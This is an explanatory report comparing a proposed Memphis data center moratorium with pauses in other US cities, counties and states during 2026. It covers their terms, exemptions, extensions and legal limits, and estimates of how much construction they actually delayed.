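The total often given in news reports, "more than 300," is best read as a minimum, because Chang (2026) used it in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* on June 30 and Davis and Olson used it again four months later. On October 7, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a total of nearly 500, including permanent bans, which is plausible given the pace in June. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 500 would be a little over 1% of them.

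These totals include pauses that have ended. By April, 50 of the 198 adopted pauses on Bommarito's list had expired or been replaced or rescinded.

By August 5, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). In April, Ohio had the most entries on Bommarito's list with 35, followed by Michigan with 34 and Georgia with 24. Tennessee had six, all of which also covered cryptocurrency mining. California had only four, but *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans that local governments there passed or proposed between June and October.

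### Public opinion

In a Gallup poll from early March 2026, seven in ten people opposed building AI data centers in their area, and 48% strongly opposed it (Washington Examiner, *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*, 2026).

Voters also decided the question directly in some places. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count of at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states during the year. By November 4, voters had decided 47 of them and chosen tighter control in 46.

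The ballot results are weaker evidence of national opinion than the poll, because organizers usually get a measure onto the ballot where opposition is already strong. Still, they suggest that voting for a pause carried little political risk for council members. The Memphis council rejected its 18-month version two weeks before most of these ballot votes.

### Why pauses spread so fast

In the documents Bommarito collected, the most common reason for a pause was that data centers didn't fit any category in the local zoning code. Data centers look like warehouses from the outside, but a very large one can use up to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as a typical commercial building and may employ only 50 to 150 people once running. A city without a category for them has to approve them under rules it wrote for something else. The council can pass a pause quickly, before anyone has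 worked out the new rules.

Pauses also spread from one place to the next, and Bommarito identifies several ways this happens. Residents read about a pause in the next town and ask for their own. Small governments often share a planning commission, consultant or attorney, who may recommend the same ordinance to each. And when one town stops accepting applications, developers look at its neighbors, which then have the same problem. An official in Northville, Michigan, said the city "saw what was going on in surrounding communities" and wanted to act first.

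By September more governments were acting before anyone had proposed a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). A town gives up very little by pausing if no developer is interested in it. CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback* notes that some pauses are in places where developers have shown little interest, so the national count of pauses overstates how much construction they affect.

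Some local governments considered a pause but did not adopt one. Cheyenne, Wyoming, decided against a one-year pause after a long public hearing, News From The States reported. Route Fifty lists two other failed proposals, in Gardner, Kansas, and in "Pulaski County, Alaska." Alaska has no counties, so the second is almost certainly Pulaski County, Arkansas, which includes Little Rock.

### Six pauses and the Memphis proposal

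The table compares the Memphis ordinance as proposed in August with six others. Savannah's terms are from the draft on its council's August 27 agenda.

| Place | Date | Length | Size covered | Exemptions | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, as proposed | First vote August 18, 2026 | One year | Any | Existing data centers | Council passed 135 days instead |
| Knoxville, Tennessee | July 7, 2026 | One year | "Large," with no figure announced | None announced | Due to run until July 2027 |
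| Nashville, Tennessee | July 21, 2026 | Until December 1 | No minimum reported | None reported | Permanent rules; a lawsuit |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | June 8, 2026 | 150 days | Any | Projects already approved | Extended to as late as October 18, 2027 |
| Tulsa, Oklahoma | February or March 2026 | Nine months | No minimum reported | Two phases of one project | Due to end in November or December |
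| Savannah, Georgia (draft) | On the agenda August 27, 2026 | 155 days, plus up to 60 | 10 MW; any size in a large converted building | Some permitted projects; hardship cases | Staff recommended approval |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | July 2025 | 100 days | No minimum reported | None reported | Extended at least three times, to September 30, 2026 |

Knoxville and Nashville operate under the same state laws as Memphis. Knoxville's council approved its pause on July 7, the same day Memphis committees first discussed data center zoning. Knoxville and Memphis had the same gap in their codes, but Knoxville had no data center proposals pending, according to the City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Its pause was much easier to defend in court because no developer had an application that state law might protect.

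Nashville wrote its pause and its permanent rules at the same time. Under the version introduced in June, the pause would have ended on November 1 or whenever the new rules took effect. *Data Center Moratorium and Zoning Framework* (Cortese, 2026) describes this version and a companion zoning bill, which would have banned data centers larger than 500,000 square feet, limited medium and large ones to industrial land, and required buffers around homes, schools and zoos.

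That size limit would have excluded the Electrolux factory and Macrohardrr, but not the smaller and much denser Minihard.

Charlotte planned to spend the first 75 days of its pause studying the effects of data centers and the next 75 proposing changes to its code. It convened a task force, held six public sessions and worked with the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, on a report about the impacts. But on October 26, 140 days into the pause, the council extended it by almost a year. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the city still needed to hire a consultant to help with policy language and the details of mitigation requirements. If the extension runs its full length, the pause will last 497 days, more than three times as long as planned.

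Charlotte's experience is a warning for Memphis, whose 135-day pause is shorter than Charlotte's first one. But Nashville passed its rules within two months of introducing them, and Olive Branch finished in ten weeks, possibly because both had a draft early on. Memphis had two outlines by September, but neither was close to a finished ordinance.

DeKalb County began a 100-day pause after a developer proposed a million-square-foot data center campus in Ellenwood, outside Atlanta. The county extended the pause in October and December 2025 while it worked on a system that would sort data centers into five classes with different standards. It later extended the pause to September 30, 2026, according to Scientific American, for a total of almost 15 months.

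Tulsa's council debated how long its pause should last before voting unanimously for nine months. OK Energy Today's *Tulsa adopts moratorium on new data centers* reports that council member Laura Bellis asked for a year but settled for nine months, which she thought would give planners enough time to write recommendations. Phil Lakin preferred 90 days with the option of an extension because he worried about lost economic opportunities. Jackie Dutton supported an indefinite pause and complained that companies were putting data centers in underserved neighborhoods. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton made a similar complaint in Memphis.

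Tulsa also exempted the first two phases of a proposed data center called Project Anthem, and its pause did not affect Project Clydesdale, which was already under construction. Exempting projects that are well advanced lowers the risk of a lawsuit, but it also leaves out the projects residents are most likely to know about and object to.

### Savannah's more detailed draft

Savannah's draft covers several points that the Memphis text left open. To prevent a company from evading the 10 MW threshold by building several 9 MW data centers side by side, the draft counts data centers together if they are within 1,000 feet of each other, share infrastructure or have the same owner. It also bans dividing a project into phases to stay under the limit.

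The draft would exempt a data center already operating in a large warehouse or factory only if it did not seek to expand its floor area or electrical capacity. If Memphis had used that language, Colossus 1 could have kept running, but xAI might have had trouble adding more processors inside the old Electrolux plant. The rule would apply only if xAI needed a permit for the work, because the pause works by stopping applications.

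Savannah would hold applications already on file until the pause ended and preserve their filing dates. Developers would keep their place in line, but this would not settle which rules apply to their applications afterward.

The city manager could grant an exception, but only if a developer showed, among other things, that it had made binding commitments to pay for infrastructure and that the pause would otherwise deprive the land of all economic use. Few industrial sites could meet that standard, since an owner can usually build a warehouse instead. The exception looks designed mainly to protect the city from a takings claim.

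The City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) summarizes the measure for the council and includes the staff's recommendation to approve it. The draft allowed the council to extend the pause only once, if it found that the study was unfinished, for a total of no more than 215 days. The council would have needed to pass a new ordinance to extend the pause repeatedly, as DeKalb County did.

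### What states did

At least 15 states considered limits or pauses on data centers in 2026, but about half the proposals had failed by the time Scientific American reported on them. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

New York was the first state to put a pause into effect. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that temporarily stopped certain state environmental permits for new "hyperscale" data centers, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*. The legislature had separately passed a one-year pause for projects above 20 MW. CRE Daily calls that the first pause passed by any state legislature, but Maine's legislature had already passed one. Davis and Olson cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the executive order had delayed nearly 1 GW of data centers by late October.

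State pauses can affect things that a city's pause can't. Memphis controls building and zoning permits, while states usually control air and water permits and can influence grid connections. Texas began an audit of projects waiting for grid connections on August 3, then froze permits from its environmental agency on September 21. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that the freeze also held up power plants that companies wanted to build on their own sites. On October 9, Oregon expanded its freeze on the use of state land to cover air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. Mississippi could have used a permit freeze like Texas's to hold up new turbines in Southaven.

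Some states also limit what their cities can do. San Antonio's council discussed a pause in August, but City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026) explains that Texas law first requires a process that takes about three months. The pause can then last 90 days, with an extension up to 180, so a Texas city could not have adopted the one-year pause that Memphis proposed. A company that builds as fast as SpaceXAI could also have finished much of a data center before the pause began.

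Bommarito found that Virginia and Pennsylvania don't allow local moratoriums, and that West Virginia passed a law in 2025 to stop its cities from pausing or banning data centers. Tennessee has no equivalent ban and doesn't limit how long a moratorium can last, so Memphis had more freedom to pause data centers than cities in those states, even with Tennessee's strong protections for builders.

The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, has called for an 18-month pause in five states. The call has no legal force, but a pause covering both Tennessee and Mississippi would address the problem Memphis faced at the state line.

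### Ordinary and broad features of the Memphis text

The one-year pause proposed in Memphis was a typical length. Among the 154 pauses for which Bommarito had a numerical length, the median was 365 days and the range was 90 to 3,650 days, or about ten years. Bloomington and Normal, Illinois, adopted six-month pauses, and Huron County, Michigan, adopted a three-year pause, according to News From The States. The 18-month proposal that failed in October was longer than usual but not extreme.

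The Memphis proposal was also typical in having few exemptions. Bommarito examined the text of 348 moratoriums and found that 77% had none. Even the proposal's broad definition of a data center was better than what most places had, because 59% of the texts did not define the use they were stopping. Permit staff in those places have to decide what counts as a data center, and a developer can challenge their decision.

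The Memphis proposal and Charlotte's definition both cover data centers of every size. Charlotte's also includes telephone switching systems and server farms. A hospital's small server building would probably have counted in Charlotte too. Savannah exempted data centers below 10 MW and certain telecommunications facilities.

The Memphis proposal covered a wider range of equipment and permits than most other pauses, and it had no known waiver process. Bommarito recommends including a waiver process, an exemption for projects that already have permits, a study plan with deadlines, and an automatic end when permanent rules take effect.

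The Memphis text was less clear about expansions than the rules in some other places. Edmond, Oklahoma, refuses rezoning and building permit applications that would allow a company to build, expand or operate a data center, Greenwood reports. Similar wording in Memphis would have prevented any dispute over whether the pause covered a new wing at Colossus 2.

Fewer than one in four of the texts Bommarito examined had the findings courts expect, meaning a written explanation of the problem and why a pause is needed. The city of Memphis published a substitute version of its ordinance in October that had findings that would have helped it in court. The stated reasons for studying large data centers included their demand for electricity, their backup generators and batteries, and possible effects on wastewater, traffic, noise and air quality.

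Memphis was slow to adopt its pause, taking nine weeks from the first vote to the last. In Boise, Idaho, Mayor Lauren McLean proposed a pause on "mega data centers" on November 6, and the council approved it on November 10 with immediate effect. Boise had no applications for such data centers, so it had less reason to hurry than Memphis.

### A large operator that was already there

Most of the places in the table were trying to prevent data centers that had not yet been built. Knoxville had no data center proposals, Nashville was trying to stop one building next to its zoo, and DeKalb County was responding to one proposed campus. In Memphis, SpaceXAI already had two working data centers and a third that was nearly built.

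A pause on construction works best before a company arrives, when it has no permits and needs the city's approval for everything. The Memphis ordinance treated SpaceXAI like a newcomer, although SpaceXAI was the company least likely to be affected.

Tulsa is the closest comparison in the table because it also had large projects under way. Its council exempted the advanced phases by name, so residents could see what the pause would not stop. The Memphis ordinance probably would not have stopped Minihard either, but people had to work that out from state law on vested rights.

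Loudoun County, Virginia, is a better comparison for the size of the industry. Bommarito calls it the largest data center market in the world, with nearly 50 million square feet of data center space built or under construction. The county concluded that Virginia law did not allow a blanket pause. Instead, in March 2025, its supervisors ended by-right approval for data centers in important industrial districts and required a special exception for each new project. Applications accepted before February 2025 stayed under the old rules.

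If the Memphis council had, like Loudoun, required special approval for data centers before March 2026, its members would have had a vote on Minihard. Writing a full set of standards would have been harder for Memphis than for Loudoun, which had decades of experience with data centers and a large planning staff, but requiring special approval is a much smaller change.

Memphis also differed from Michigan and Georgia in that developers could still build nearby, in Southaven. In southeast Michigan, so many communities adopted pauses that a developer who wanted to be near Detroit's power lines and fiber could not easily move next door.

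A city can also negotiate with an operator. Route Fifty reports that the National League of Cities lists Memphis among four cities with "comprehensive development agreements." That term overstates what Memphis has if it refers to the community benefits ordinance, which only directs how the city spends part of the tax it already collects. St. Louis, also on the list, negotiated about $15 million in benefits for one project while it was still a proposal. The developer also agreed to targets for hiring, wages and transparency, which Jana Swearengen-Washington wanted from companies in Memphis.

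### How much construction the pauses delayed

SemiAnalysis checked individual projects to estimate how much the pauses slow construction. In September it found about 20 GW of planned data centers in places with local restrictions and estimated that 1.5 GW faced a delay. By mid-October it estimated that three projects faced delays, totaling about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is 11% of the capacity in those places and equals about 6% of the 38 GW the firm expected to come online in 2027. The October estimate excludes the Texas permit freeze.

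The firm found that pauses tend to leave projects unaffected because they cover the wrong site, permit or time period. Most of the projects were already protected or did not need the paused approval until after the pause would end. For similar reasons, the Memphis proposal would not have affected SpaceXAI's current projects.

The estimate doesn't include projects that developers never proposed because of a pause, which are hard to count. It also covers only delays caused by the pauses. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, estimated that local opposition of all kinds had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by early 2025, before most of the pauses existed. Both figures could be right, because residents can stop a project without a moratorium by persuading officials to reject a rezoning.

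A developer wanted to build a $1 billion data center campus, backed by Meta, on more than 1,000 acres in Howell Township, Michigan. The township adopted a six-month pause, and the developer later withdrew its rezoning request. The pause may have contributed, but the project needed the township's approval anyway and might have failed without a pause.

Barkin and colleagues think the larger risk is to data centers planned for 2028, most of which had not started construction by November. They worry more about states than cities. The firm expects Texas alone to account for close to 30% of the capacity the country adds that year, so a long permit freeze there could matter more than hundreds of local pauses.

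### What completed pauses led to

Some pauses led to new rules. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause after less than five weeks because it had adopted a new zoning district for technology businesses. Coweta County, Georgia, passed a permanent data center ordinance within its original 180-day pause. Social Circle, Georgia, extended its pause once, then began requiring a special use permit for data centers in January 2026.

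An older example is East Wenatchee, Washington, where cryptocurrency miners were using large amounts of power. The city adopted temporary controls in March 2018 and extended them that November. It held public workshops and consulted the local electric utility. In 2019 it adopted permanent limits on location and noise, and required verification that the utility had enough capacity. Bommarito considers this the clearest success in the survey. The process took well over a year, even though the operations there were much smaller than SpaceXAI's.

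Extensions are more common than Bommarito's figures suggest. The survey found 17 extensions across 98 pauses, but it ended in April, when many pauses were only a few months old. Charlotte and DeKalb County have since extended theirs, and Edmond's council voted 5–0 on November 9 to continue its pause until June 30, 2027. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August. On November 9, its council debated proposed rules for more than three hours before sending part of them back to the planning commission.

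Lawsuits have been less common than extensions, though developers have sued Nashville and Hill County, Texas. Governments have also made mistakes that could expose them to legal challenges. Jones County, Georgia, rescinded its data center zoning amendments in November 2025 after discovering that it had not given proper public notice, and planned to start again.

Douglas County and Troup County, both in Georgia, each adopted a 90-day pause in 2025. Both pauses appear to have expired without new rules to replace them. Troup County was responding to a proposed $9.7 billion campus that would have used nearly 600 MW.
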